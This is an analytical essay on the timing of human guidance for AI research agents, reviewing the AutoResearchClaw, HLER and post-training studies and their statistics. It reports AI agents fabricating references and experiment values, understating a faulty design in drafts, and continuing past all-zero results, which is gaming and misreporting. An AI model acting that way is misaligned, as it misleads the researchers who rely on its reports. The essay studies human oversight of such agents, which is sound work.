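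None of these comparisons reaches the usual 5% threshold. The published accept rates are more favourable to CoPilot, with seven of eight valid papers accepted against two of eight (p = 0.04), but they leave out the topics where each mode failed. Seven modes also make 21 possible pairs, so one low p-value would not be surprising. An approximate test of all seven modes at once gives p = 0.28.

McNemar's test would suit these results better, since all the modes had the same topics, but it needs the outcome for every topic in every mode, which Liu and colleagues don't report. In the best case for CoPilot, it succeeded on both of the topics where Full-Auto did and on five more, which gives a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.06. If there was even one topic where only Full-Auto succeeded, the p-value rises to 0.13.

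A separate test in the same paper gives some idea of how much results vary from run to run. Liu and colleagues ran Full-Auto three times on each of the ten topics and kept the best paper, because "a single unlucky branch" in a run can decide the outcome. All ten topics now had a finished paper, and mean quality was 5.62, compared with 4.03 in the single runs. This gain of 1.59 points was larger than the gain from early guidance (0.25) or late guidance (1.05). Three papers were accepted, the same number as with each of those modes.

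This weakens the case for either kind of guidance alone but slightly strengthens the case for CoPilot. Three unguided attempts per topic led to three acceptances, while one CoPilot attempt per topic led to seven. Liu and colleagues caution against comparing the best-of-three results with the single runs, so the comparison is only rough, but it makes it harder to attribute CoPilot's whole lead to lucky runs.

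CoPilot probably beats Full-Auto, but the experiment provides little evidence about the order of the modes in between. The paper's claim that targeted guidance "consistently outperforms" both extremes is too strong for one run per topic.

More runs would settle much of this at low cost. If the true acceptance rates were the observed ones, about 70 runs in each of the four modes would give an 80% chance of detecting the excess from combining early and late guidance. Liu and colleagues put the cost of a run at $3 to $15 in language-model fees, so those 280 runs would cost roughly $840 to $4,200. Some should be on new topics, since rerunning the same ten would show only how guidance affects those ten.

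### Who scored the papers

The scores themselves may favour some modes, and more runs wouldn't fix that. This is a concern because the account of the seven-mode experiment gives the scale and the threshold but omits who or what assigned the scores.

The scores in the main table probably come from a language model inside the pipeline. The best evidence is topic T10, the only case with published details. Its two papers have overall scores of 4.0 and 8.0, the same scores they received at stage 20, the pipeline's own quality check. The project file for ResearchClaw, an earlier version of the software, describes stage 20 as "automated quality scoring". According to *ARC Bench*, the benchmark also includes a separate rubric for grading papers by hand, but nothing in the description of the experiment suggests that anyone used it.

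Stage 20 is also one of the stages that receive guidance. According to AutoResearchClaw's guide, the released software adds a comment on a stage to the language model's prompt for that stage. If the experiment worked the same way, the scorer's prompt included a human comment in CoPilot, Gate-Only, Post-Experiment and Step-by-Step. A comment such as "accept the paper if its claims match the logs" would give it a criterion for scoring. Guidance could also affect the score by leading to a rejection. In ResearchClaw, a rejection at stage 20 sends the study back to the outline for another attempt, so a weak paper could get a second chance with the same scorer.

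The results fit this worry closely. The four modes with guidance at stage 20, the scoring stage, have mean scores of 5.03, 5.08, 5.19 and 7.27, all above the acceptance threshold of 5. The three without it have mean scores of 4.03, 4.28 and 4.86, all below the threshold. Placing Thorough in the second group assumes that it pauses at the end of each phase, as the guide's equivalent mode does, which would mean stages 19 and 23.

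A late check could also produce this pattern by improving the papers. The published data can't distinguish that from influence on the scorer. Telling them apart would require a scorer that sees only the finished papers and doesn't know which mode produced them. Influence on the scorer also wouldn't explain all of the results, since CoPilot scores more than two points higher than three other modes that have guidance at stage 20.

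The score may also not measure claim faithfulness at all. In another test, Liu and colleagues switched off the pipeline's automatic check of numbers, and five papers scored 5 or more. Three of the five contained values that no experiment had produced. The score is therefore poor evidence of whether late guidance has made a paper more faithful to its data.

### The 25-topic comparison

Liu and colleagues also compared CoPilot with Full-Auto on all 25 machine-learning topics in their benchmark, and they documented the scoring for this comparison much better. Two AI agents separately scored each study's experiment and the write-up of its results, not a finished paper, against 8 to 11 criteria. The agents looked again at any criterion on which they differed by more than 0.20, and the final score is the average of their two scores. A human expert scored a subset under the same rules.

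The criteria fall into three groups. Code development covers whether the program implements the methods it names. Code execution covers whether the experiments ran and saved proper measurements, preferably over several seeds. Result analysis covers whether the write-up includes a conclusion on each hypothesis, real numbers to support it, and the study's limits. Scores run from 0 to 1, and result analysis counts for half the total.

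| Part of the score | Full-Auto | CoPilot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | 0.938 | 0.968 | 0.030 |
| Code execution | 0.562 | 0.578 | 0.016 |
| Result analysis | 0.442 | 0.523 | 0.081 |
| Overall | 0.596 | 0.648 | 0.052 |

CoPilot scores higher on every part, but only slightly. Its overall lead is about 5% of the scale, compared with more than a third of the scale in the seven-mode experiment. Some of that gap makes sense, because the two tests measure different things and comments on a draft can't improve an experiment that is already over. Still, guidance helped much less where the judges were separate from the pipeline. The paper gives no measure of uncertainty for these averages, and in the subset that Liu and colleagues audited, the judges' scores for a single criterion differed by up to 0.10 on average. Averaging over many criteria and topics removes much of that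 noise, but perhaps not enough to make a lead of 0.052 reliable.

Nearly four-fifths of the lead comes from result analysis, partly because it has double weight. Code execution, the closest of the three measures to feasibility, hardly changed. If early guidance mainly made impossible experiments possible, we would expect code execution to rise more. Guidance therefore appears to have improved the analysis of results more than it helped experiments run.

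Early guidance may help less on *ARC Bench* because each topic comes with a briefing that contains hypotheses, the conditions to compare, suitable datasets and an estimate of the computing time. An agent that starts from such a briefing has fewer chances to choose a hopeless design than one that starts with only a question.

Guidance before the experiment can also improve the analysis. If a comment on the design leads to an experiment in which the methods actually differ, the write-up has something definite to report, and its score for result analysis rises even if nobody comments on the analysis. The 25-topic comparison can't separate this effect from that of late guidance because it had neither a Pre-Experiment nor a Post-Experiment mode.

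## An oversized design and an all-zero result: two AutoResearchClaw topics

Averages over ten topics don't show what a comment changed in a particular study, and Liu and colleagues describe the guidance for only two. On T02, which compares ways of combining several models into one, early guidance shrank the design. On T10, which compares ways of estimating a model's accuracy from a small dataset, the unguided run produced a paper whose main results were all zero.

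### Cutting T02 from 240 cells to 60

T02 covers three ways to combine models into an ensemble. Bagging trains many models on random samples of the data and pools their predictions. Boosting trains models one after another, giving more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. Stacking trains one more model to combine the predictions of the others.

The agents planned a factorial design, which tests every combination of the chosen settings, so adding a setting with four options makes the experiment four times as large. Their design had 240 combinations, or cells. The scripted guidance cut it to 60 and prescribed statistical tests. Liu and colleagues don't list the settings, name the tests or give T02's scores, so we can't tell how much the guidance improved the paper.

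This example uses invented settings and run times. Suppose the plan tests every combination of three ensemble methods, five datasets, four ensemble sizes and four levels of deliberate error in the training labels, which makes 3 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 240 cells. Keeping only two sizes and two error levels leaves 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 60 cells. The budget is 600 seconds, the upper end of AutoResearchClaw's default time limit.

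| Assumed time per cell | Complete repetitions of 240 cells | Complete repetitions of 60 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 5 | 20 |
| 1 second | 2 | 10 |
| 2 seconds | 1 | 5 |
| 4 seconds | 0 (150 cells finish) | 2 |

At half a second per training run, both designs fit 1,200 runs into the budget, but the smaller one repeats each comparison 20 times instead of five. This halves the standard error of the difference between two methods in the same setting. If accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point across runs, that standard error falls from 0.63 points to 0.32.

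Cutting the design can also remove settings that matter. If boosting improves up to 50 models and then gets worse, a design that tests only 10 and 200 models could miss the peak. Whoever makes the cut needs to know which settings matter for the question, so a specialist's advice is probably more useful here than a general rule about size.

At four seconds per cell, the larger design doesn't finish even once. AutoResearchClaw's coding instructions require one repetition of every condition before the program starts varying parameters, so an interrupted run still leaves results to compare.

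### When no result can be significant

A late reviewer can often replace an unsuitable test without new data, but sometimes the planned number of repetitions is too small for any result to be significant. This can happen with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice for paired measurements. The example below is again an illustration, not a report of T02.

Suppose an agent compares boosting with bagging in five repetitions. In each one, it trains both on the same data, tests them on the same items and subtracts bagging's accuracy from boosting's. The Wilcoxon test ranks the five differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. The sum ranges from zero, if boosting loses every time, to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, if it wins every time.

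If the methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the five signs have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns. Exactly one pattern gives each extreme sum, 15 or zero. A two-sided test counts both extremes, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. With six repetitions, the minimum is 2/2⁶ = 0.03125. In general, it is 2/2ⁿ for n pairs, assuming no difference is exactly zero.

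Boosting could therefore win all five repetitions by ten percentage points and still miss the 5% threshold. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, says the test has "zero power" with five or fewer pairs. Six pairs can meet the threshold only if all six differences point the same way. If even the smallest one points the other way, the p-value is back at 4/64, or 0.0625. Seven pairs allow one difference in the opposite direction if it is one of the two smallest, which agrees with the critical values in Durham University's *Values for the Wilcoxon signed-rank Test*.

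It's easy to underestimate how many wins a significant result needs. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a study of AI code review with eight test cases, originally stated that five wins and no losses would be enough, but was corrected after a review to require six wins. Its sign test, which counts only wins and losses, has the same minimum p-values as the Wilcoxon test. The study also notes that repeating the same cases doesn't help, because each pair is a case and repetition adds no new pairs.

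The problem gets worse when a design involves many comparisons. In the invented version of T02, the 240-cell design compares three pairs of methods in each of 80 settings, for 240 tests. Dividing the 5% threshold by 240 gives about 0.0002, and the Wilcoxon test needs at least 14 repetitions to produce a p-value that low. The 60-cell design has 60 tests and needs at least 12 repetitions. Anyone could work out before the experiment starts that, at half a second per cell, the large design has only five repetitions and can't produce a significant result, while the small one has 20 and can.

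A late reviewer who receives the five-repetition study has a few ways out, but none is as good as planning a sixth repetition:

- She could switch to a one-sided test, which counts only one extreme and gives 1/32, or about 0.03. But this is valid only if the researchers chose the direction in advance. If she picks whichever direction the data favour, the true false-positive rate is still 0.0625.
- She could use a paired t-test, which takes the sizes of the differences into account. Gains of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points give a p-value of about 0.0001. The t-test assumes that the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, though, and five values are too few to check that. Switching after the Wilcoxon test has failed also gives the study a second chance at a false positive.
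- She could count every test item as a separate observation, but this confuses more measurements of the same trained model with more training runs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) avoids this mistake in a pilot with three training seeds. All three differences were positive, yet an exact test gave p = 2/8, or 0.25. The paper treats a separate p-value pooled over prompts as merely descriptive, because repeated prompts to one model are not independent training runs.

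The t-test might have been the better choice from the beginning. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026), a paper on search systems research, argues that the Wilcoxon test can support a claim about the average difference only if the differences are symmetric, even with a larger sample. An early reviewer could reasonably prefer either test, and she has the advantage of choosing the test and the number of repetitions together, before she knows which choice favours the new method.

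### Eight strategies with zero bias

T10 is about which cross-validation strategy works best for choosing a model when data are scarce. Cross-validation is a way to estimate how accurate a model will be on new data. The researcher splits the data into parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. Leave-one-out cross-validation makes each item its own part, so a dataset of 100 items requires 100 training runs. The bias of the estimate is how far it is, on average, above or below the model's true accuracy.

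Both the Full-Auto run and the CoPilot run finished a paper, but the experiments behind them were very different.

| Step | Full-Auto | CoPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Debate about hypotheses | Agents accepted the hypotheses without checking whether the strategies would give distinguishable results | Agents questioned whether the design could detect a difference and whether leave-one-out would fit the time limit, then narrowed the hypotheses |
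| Human guidance | None | Scripted comments on the literature, hypotheses, design, writing and final quality |
| Experiment | Eight strategies, all with zero bias and zero variance | Nine procedures with measurable differences in bias |
| Automatic warnings | The software flagged identical conditions, but the run continued | The paper reported the warnings as limitations |
| Number check | Passed | Passed |
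| Paper | Could not say which strategy is preferable | Offered an exploratory comparison and stated its limits |
| Score | 4.0 | 8.0 |

CoPilot's guidance for the experiment was to check that the strategies produced nonzero contrasts and to make leave-one-out fit the time budget. Its guidance for the paper was to keep the claims within the logged results.

Full-Auto's zero variance in all eight strategies points to a fault in the program or the task, because accuracy estimates from small samples normally vary from one split to the next. Liu and colleagues don't identify the cause. AutoResearchClaw had several chances to catch the problem. Its coding instructions require a trial run, which should have printed a warning and made the task harder, so either the agent skipped the trial or the trial didn't fix it. A later check flagged the identical conditions but couldn't stop the run.

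### True numbers and informative numbers

The Full-Auto paper passed the number check because the check compares the numbers in a paper with a list of values that the experiments produced. The experiments did produce zeros, so the zeros in the paper were accurate, but they couldn't be used to answer the question.

A result is informative if it would probably have been different had the answer been different. Bayes' rule makes this precise. For two rival hypotheses A and B,

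odds of A after the result = odds of A before × P(result | A) / P(result | B).

Suppose hypothesis A is that leave-one-out has less bias than the other strategies, and hypothesis B is that it has more. If a bug makes the program print zero every time, a result of zero has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses. The ratio is therefore 1, and the odds don't change. More repetitions wouldn't help, because each one would also have a ratio of 1.

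If a working experiment finds only tiny differences between strategies, that is still good evidence that the choice of strategy matters little. But the researcher needs some reason to believe that the experiment would have detected a larger difference. For T10, she could add a method with a known flaw, such as measuring accuracy on the model's training data. This usually makes a model look better than it is, so a working program should report a clear bias. If it reports zero there too, the program is broken. Reviewers of registered reports ask for this kind of quality check before data collection.

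T10 also does not fit neatly into the division between feasibility and claim faithfulness. The experiment was feasible in that it ran to the end, and a paper that simply reported eight zeros would be faithful to its data. A reviewer who checked only those two things could approve an uninformative study.

### What the two runs can't separate

T10 alone proves that a paper can pass an automatic number check and still fail to answer its question. It's much weaker evidence about when people should step in, because CoPilot had guidance both before and after the experiment.

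The early guidance probably mattered more in this case. Better wording couldn't have made the eight strategies differ, and the early instruction to check for nonzero contrasts directly addressed the failure. The late guidance may have helped the paper state its limits and make only claims the logs supported. The comment on the final quality check may also have influenced the scorer directly.

Luck is another possible explanation. The AI agents questioned whether the design could detect differences in the CoPilot run, but not in the Full-Auto run. A scripted comment on the literature or the hypotheses may have prompted that discussion, but the agents might also have had it in a second unguided run. Liu and colleagues also ran T10 in Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment modes. The papers from those runs could help show the separate effects of guidance before and after experiments, but the published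 case study doesn't include them.

### Would a late rerun have fixed it?

Liu and colleagues conclude from T10 that late guidance on the writing "cannot recover missing experimental evidence". That is true if the reviewer can only edit the draft, but a reviewer who sees the analysis and can order another experiment has a much better chance of obtaining that evidence.

AutoResearchClaw can rerun experiments after the analysis, and its published algorithm allows up to ten rounds per hypothesis. The Full-Auto run could have used another round, but it continued with the all-zero results. In the released co-pilot mode, a person decides whether to rerun the experiments or continue and, according to AutoResearchClaw's guide, can also send the work back to an earlier stage. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes a similar option, in which a reviewer has the agents repeat a stage with her notes.

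With that power, a late reviewer could probably have repaired T10. Eight identical zeros are easy to spot, and the software had already flagged them. If a bug caused them, she could have asked for a correction and a rerun. If the task was too easy to separate the strategies, she would have had to send the study back to the design stage. The benchmark's experiments take less than ten minutes each, so either repair would have been quick. A rerun for this reason also carries little risk of bias, because her objection to the zeros doesn't depend on which strategy she hopes will win. The risk would be greater if she ordered a rerun because her favourite strategy had lost.

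How much early review saves therefore depends on the price of a failed experiment. Suppose a share p of studies has a serious design flaw, an early reviewer catches a share q of those flaws, and a wasted run costs c. Early review then saves pqc per study on average. With p at 30%, q at 50% and a run that costs $15, the saving is $2.25, which would pay for very little of an expert's time. If the run costs $10,000, the saving is $1,500. (The two percentages are assumptions, and the formula ignores flaws that a late reviewer also misses.)

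Some direct evidence suggests that guidance between rounds can help. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes a test of autoresearch, a loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent reads its results, edits a training program and tries again. The task was to train a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. After the loop finished, Prolific gave its results to the same AI model in a single session with five minutes of human steering. In 1,507 comparisons by 300 people, the win rate of the loop's outputs levelled off below chance, and the steered session produced the only decisive wins. But the steered session started with everything the loop had found, so the steering may not fully explain those wins. Prolific also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it recruits people for studies like this one.

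## HLER: three human decision points in AI-assisted economics

A badly designed economics study rarely shows as clear a sign of failure as T10's eight zeros. Economists can seldom run experiments on whole populations, so they try to infer cause and effect from surveys and official records. A statistics program will produce a plausible estimate from those data even if the study's design can't answer the question.

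HLER, short for Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research, is a pipeline for AI-assisted economics studies. It pauses for a human decision three times, twice before the final estimates and once after them. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared HLER with a version that never pauses. They report critical failures in 16% of runs with HLER and 72% of runs with the other version.

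### Three gates and fixed code

HLER divides a study among eight agents. Some call a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to propose questions, criticise the design and interpret the results. The agents that build the dataset and estimate the effects run fixed code, so the same data and settings always give the same numbers. They also save their scripts, which lets other people repeat the analysis.

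At the question gate, a person picks a research question from the candidates the agents propose. At the identification gate, she decides whether the design can isolate cause and effect. At the publication gate, she reviews the results and the draft and decides whether to release the paper. She can adapt her decisions to the particular study, whereas the comments in AutoResearchClaw are scripted.

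Zhu and colleagues describe the gates as preregistration that the software enforces. A researcher can't see the final estimates until she has approved a design. This is still a weaker commitment than a registered report, because the researcher is in charge of the study and doesn't have to convince an outsider. The analysis can also change after she approves it, because agents review the draft and may ask for more tests. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier version of the system, from March 2026, which had only the question and publication gates. In 10 of its 12 completed runs, the AI reviewer asked in its first report for more robustness checks, which repeat the analysis with different settings.

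Each gate also applies to only one run. Runs cost about a dollar each, so a researcher could still start dozens and report only the best, which Zhu and Wang call "a form of automated p-hacking". HLER logs every question it generates, including those the researcher doesn't choose, but the logs help readers only if the researcher shares them.

### What the identification gate has to judge

An identification strategy is a study's argument that it can isolate cause and effect using observed data. One of the most common is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group.

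*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains the method with Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which some states expanded and others did not. These invented figures show the share of residents with health insurance.

| States | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded Medicaid | 80% | 88% | +8 points |
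| Did not expand | 82% | 85% | +3 points |

The estimated effect of the expansion is 8 − 3 = 5 points. The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate depends on parallel trends, the assumption that insurance would have changed by the same amount in both groups if no state had expanded Medicaid.

Suppose the expanding states also had a jobs boom, and their share would have risen by 6 points anyway. The true effect is then 2 points, but the calculation still gives 5 because it includes the 3-point difference in trends. A larger survey would reduce the sampling error but not this bias.

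Nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy, so researchers check whether the groups were already diverging beforehand. Roth and colleagues warn that such tests often have too little power to detect a real difference. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) measures the consequences by simulating a policy with no effect. When the groups diverged by 0.10 standard deviations per period, the analysis found a false effect in 72% of the simulated datasets. Among the datasets that passed the test for earlier divergence, the false-positive rate was still 25%, five times the intended rate.

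An automatic test can therefore expose a bad comparison, but passing the test doesn't guarantee that the comparison is good. Someone also needs to know what else was happening in the two groups at the time, and an expert can often explain that before anyone estimates an effect.

### The 200-run comparison

Zhu and colleagues ran HLER and an unconstrained baseline 25 times each on four datasets. UK Biobank holds health data on about 500,000 people. The China Health and Nutrition Survey has followed households since 1989, and the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study covers adults aged 45 and over. The fourth dataset is a population register from Liaoning, in north-eastern China, covering about 1749 to 1909.

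Both versions used the same language model and the same prompts for the reasoning agents they shared. The baseline had no gates, and its language model wrote the code for preparing data and estimating effects, so the comparison tests gates and fixed code together.

Three experts with PhDs in economics or quantitative social science judged every run without knowing which version had produced it. They decided by majority whether it met each of three criteria. A feasible study has the variables it needs and a design that suits the data. Credible identification requires plausible assumptions and attention to other explanations. Consistent output has text that matches the estimates, conclusions that don't go too far, and real references. This last criterion is close to claim faithfulness. The experts agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect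 agreement.

| Out of 100 runs each | Baseline | HLER |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 37 | 83 |
| Credible identification | 31 | 65 |
| Consistent output | 29 | 78 |
| Critical failure | 72 | 16 |

All four differences are far too large to attribute to chance. The blinding may have been imperfect, though, because an HLER run could end with a record that a person had refused to approve the study, and the baseline never produced such a record.

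The baseline's low feasibility rate, 37% of runs, is also puzzling. In Zhu and Wang's March tests, 87% of the generated questions were feasible when the agent had a description of the dataset's variables, compared with 41% when it didn't. That gain came before any person chose a question. If the June baseline had the same description, we would expect a much higher rate. Perhaps the experts judged whole studies more strictly than questions. Or the baseline may have lacked the description, in which case part of HLER's advantage comes from better information about the data.

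Zhu and colleagues predicted that HLER would help most on the datasets least familiar to the language model. As a rough measure of familiarity, they counted the search results for each dataset's name in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The Liaoning register, with two results, fits the prediction, since failures fell from 88% to 16%. But the retirement survey has the next fewest results (5,175) and showed the smallest improvement, from 64% to 20%. UK Biobank and the nutrition survey, both more familiar by this measure, improved more.

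### When a stopped study counts as a success

The 16% figure depends on an unusual scoring rule. If the person at the publication gate withholds a study because of a flaw, Zhu and colleagues count the run as "containment" rather than a failure. They reason that HLER should keep unreliable claims from being published but doesn't have to turn every run into a paper.

The rule explains how 35 of the 100 HLER runs could miss the identification criterion when only 16 failed. The experts did not find the identification credible in at least 19 runs that did not count as failures. The person presumably withheld those runs, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how many she withheld.

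No one could withhold a baseline run, so all of the baseline's flawed studies counted against it. A fairer comparison would count every run that missed at least one criterion, whether or not a person later stopped it. The baseline had about 72 such runs. For HLER, the published figures give a range from 35, if the same runs missed several criteria, to 74 (17 + 35 + 22), if no run missed more than one. The true number is probably nearer 35, since the baseline's 203 missed criteria were concentrated in about 72 runs. If so, HLER roughly halves the share of flawed studies, compared with a cut of more than three-quarters in the headline figures.

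The headline failure rate is still useful to someone who mainly wants to avoid publishing false claims. But a reviewer who rejected every paper would have a failure rate of zero, so we also need to know how many good papers got through. At most 65 of the 100 HLER runs can have met all three criteria, compared with about 28 in the baseline. If the person withheld 19 studies, the 16 failures were among 81 released papers, a failure rate of about 20%.

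### Failures by family

The experts also gave each failed run a label for its most serious flaw.

| Family | Main flaw | Baseline | HLER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Infeasible question | 17 | 4 |
| Design | Identification | 15 | 5 |
| Claim | Fabricated references or facts | 21 | 3 |
| Claim | Misinterpreted results | 18 | 3 |
| Neither | Data processing or code | 1 | 1 |
| | All failed runs | 72 | 16 |

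Design failures fell from 32 to 9 and claim failures from 39 to 6, as we would expect if people repaired designs at the early gates and claims at the publication gate. However, a person at the publication gate could also have removed design failures from the table by withholding those studies, and fixed code may have prevented some misreported estimates without human help.

The table also omits many flaws because each run has only one label. A run with a hopeless design and invented references, for example, appears in only one row. In the baseline, 69 runs lacked credible identification, but only 15 of them have it as their main flaw.

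HLER and the baseline each had only one data-processing failure, although HLER used fixed code and the baseline's language model wrote its own. Zhu and colleagues take HLER's single failure as confirmation that fixed code is reliable, but the comparison provides little evidence of its benefit.

### Are the gates better than chance?

Zhu and colleagues did an 80-run ablation on the nutrition and retirement surveys to separate the effect of the gates from that of the fixed code. They ran each of the four on/off combinations 20 times. The cells show failed runs.

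| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Model-written code | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

With fixed code, the gates reduced failures by 15 percentage points, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.48. With model-written code, the reduction was 25 points (p = 0.20). Across both kinds of code, 13 of 40 runs failed with gates and 21 of 40 without (p = 0.11). There is stronger evidence that fixed code reduces failures, since 11 of 40 runs failed with fixed code and 23 of 40 with model-written code (p = 0.01).

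The gates may well help, since the difference is in the expected direction in both rows. But we can't distinguish their effect from chance using the ablation, and the claim that gates and code both "contribute independently" is stronger than the data support. If the true failure rates were 20% and 35%, it would take about 138 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The language-model fees for those 276 runs would be about $400 at most, but a person would have to staff the gates in half of them.

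Even the observed effect is hard to interpret, for two reasons. If the containment rule also applied here, some of the reduction came from stopping bad studies rather than improving them. HLER also has "gate-specific approval agents" with their own prompts, which the main baseline lacked. If the ablation removed those agents along with the gates, their AI review may account for some of the effect attributed to the person.

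The results suggest that gates and fixed code overlap, each partly making up for the lack of the other. The gates lowered the failure rate by 25 points when the code was unreliable and by 15 points when it was fixed. Zhu and colleagues instead see a hint that the two safeguards reinforce each other, because removing both adds 50 points to the failure rate, more than the 40-point sum from removing each alone. The ten-point difference is very uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from −30 to +50, so the data don't rule out reinforcement.

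The ablation switched all three gates on or off together, which is the main limitation for the question of timing. AutoResearchClaw had separate early and late modes. A comparable test of HLER would need one version with only the question and identification gates and another with only the publication gate. It would also need a different scoring rule, because only a refusal at the publication gate counts as containment, so a version with that gate alone could get a low failure rate without improving any study.

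### A formula for dividing attention

Zhu and colleagues also propose a mathematical model of how a researcher should divide her effort. At each stage of the work, she spends a share λ on that stage's gate and the remaining 1 − λ on general oversight of the workflow. The best share is

λ* = (1/ψ_A) × ln(χ n ψ_A / ψ_Z).

Here n is the number of candidate outputs the AI agent generates at that stage, and χ measures how similar they are in quality. The productivity of effort is ψ_A at the gate and ψ_Z in general oversight.

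The formula comes from an equation for the quality of the work, Q:

ln Q = constant + ψ_Z(1 − λ) − χ n e^(−ψ_A λ).

General oversight raises ln Q at a constant rate. Effort at the gate reduces the last term, the burden of handling many candidates, but with diminishing returns. She should keep adding effort at the gate until an extra unit is worth no more there than in general oversight.

Suppose an agent generates five candidate designs, with χ = 2, ψ_A = 4 and ψ_Z = 2. The best share of her effort to spend at the gate is ln(2 × 5 × 4 / 2)/4 = ln(20)/4, or about 0.75. With a single candidate, it falls to 0.35. With 14 or more, the formula gives a share above 1, so she should spend all her effort there. If general oversight were more productive, with ψ_Z of at least 40 for five candidates, the best share would be zero and the stage would need no gate.

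These values are invented, and Zhu and colleagues didn't measure any of the four quantities in their experiment. The formula also has no term for timing, so a gate before the estimates and a gate after them get the same share if their four values are the same. It leaves out the resources lost on a wasted run, the bias from knowing the results, and the chance that a flaw is still repairable. Zhu and colleagues write that a positive share "binds attention to the gate before downstream estimates are visible", but that timing comes from where they placed HLER's gates, not from the formula.

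The same researchers, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), say more about timing in *pAI-Econ-claude*, a July follow-up on economic theory, where agents build mathematical models instead of analysing data. They argue that people should concentrate on decisions that are hard to reverse. Their strictest gate comes when the researcher chooses the equilibrium concept, the definition of a stable outcome in the model. An error there undermines every later result, whereas "an over-stated interpretation can be corrected in place at any time". They also want checks to happen while a flaw is still visible, because a proof that assumes the sign of a term without stating it still looks valid in the finished paper.

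The HLER paper compares this workflow with an ordinary request to the same AI model on five tasks. Two evaluators, a human economist and a language model, preferred the workflow's paper in four of the five, a result that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). The biggest gain came on a task whose prompt falsely described the US candy market as a monopoly. An early check flagged the error, the researcher confirmed it, and the agents built a model with two competing firms, while the ordinary request led to a monopoly model.

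This example supports early review, but the researchers planted the false premise to see whether the check would find it. A later check of the proofs also corrected a false claim in the same paper, so early review doesn't account for all of the gain. The workflow used 4.6 to 18 times as much of the computing allowance and received more expert input, and *pAI-Econ-claude* acknowledges that the test can't show how much any one component contributed.

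### A design fault that reached the last gate

In one HLER run, late review caught a faulty design. The system proposed to study whether China's New Rural Cooperative Medical Scheme, a health insurance programme, affected inflammation. It planned to compare rural residents, who could join the scheme, with urban residents before and after 2006, using the China Health and Nutrition Survey. The outcome was C-reactive protein, a substance in the blood that rises with inflammation. The proposal passed the question gate because the topic was important and a blood test is an objective measure.

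At the identification stage, the fixed code tested for pre-existing differences in trends and found a large one (t = −4, p < 0.001), but the study continued. According to Zhu and colleagues, early drafts understated the problem and suggested that restricting the sample might fix it. The agents treated it as a reason not to publish only after further rounds of review, and the person at the publication gate then refused to approve the paper. The identification gate was the obvious place to stop the study, but the published account doesn't explain what happened there.

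Late review could catch this fault because the code had recorded the test result. But the person could only stop the paper, since fixing it would have required finding a better comparison group and starting again.

Someone who knew the insurance scheme could have objected before the analysis. Lin and Zai (2025), in *The role of supply responses in public insurance expansion*, explain that the scheme began in 2003 in 11% of counties and reached nearly all of them by 2008. A single starting date of 2006 therefore treats some people as uninsured when they already had insurance. Richer counties also tended to join earlier, which makes the effects of the scheme hard to separate from those of local wealth.

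A more basic problem is that the study may have been infeasible from the start. The China Health and Nutrition Survey's *biomarker data* page lists C-reactive protein among the blood measures from 2009, and *Markers of Iron Status Are Associated with Risk of Hyperuricemia*, which also uses the survey, states that the 2009 round was the first to collect fasting blood. Without earlier blood samples, nobody could have estimated how C-reactive protein was changing before 2006. The run may have used another measure for its test, or the published account may leave out a step. If the account is accurate, the question gate missed this problem, and the publication gate stopped the study for a different reason.

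In another run, review of the drafts narrowed a claim without stopping the paper. HLER used the retirement survey to study whether insurance for urban employees led older people to use more outpatient care. It used machine learning to adjust for other differences between people. But people often moved into this insurance when they retired, and poor health can itself lead to retirement, so this adjustment couldn't establish whether insurance increased spending or sicker people were more likely to become insured. Early drafts claimed that insurance had caused the increase. After review, the paper reported only that insurance and spending tended to rise together, and it toned down its policy advice. The revised claim was more accurate, but the study still couldn't answer its original question.

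## Training language models with agents: guidance before the run or in the middle

HLER runs its final estimates once, so "before" and "after" are easy to tell apart. An agent that trains a language model may run a dozen experiments in a row and use each result to plan the next, so a person can also step in mid-run. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried human guidance at two points in such runs. A review of the plan before training changed the agent's starting strategy, but the agent then got stuck in the new one. A single mid-run instruction to switch strategies raised the final score on three benchmarks by up to 17.44 points. The two tests differed in too many ways to show which timing is better.

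### Strategy and execution

A newly built language model, called a base model, can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Post-training is the further training that makes it useful. The agents in this study could choose among several post-training methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on questions paired with good answers and becomes more likely to produce answers like them. According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook, this mainly teaches formatting and the basics of following instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The model can discover methods that were not in any example, but it learns little from questions it always gets wrong, because all its answers to them get the same score.

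Lim and colleagues define a strategy as the choice of training algorithm, data source and training stages, so moving from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning changes the strategy. Execution is everything else, such as formatting the data, fixing bugs and setting the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model.

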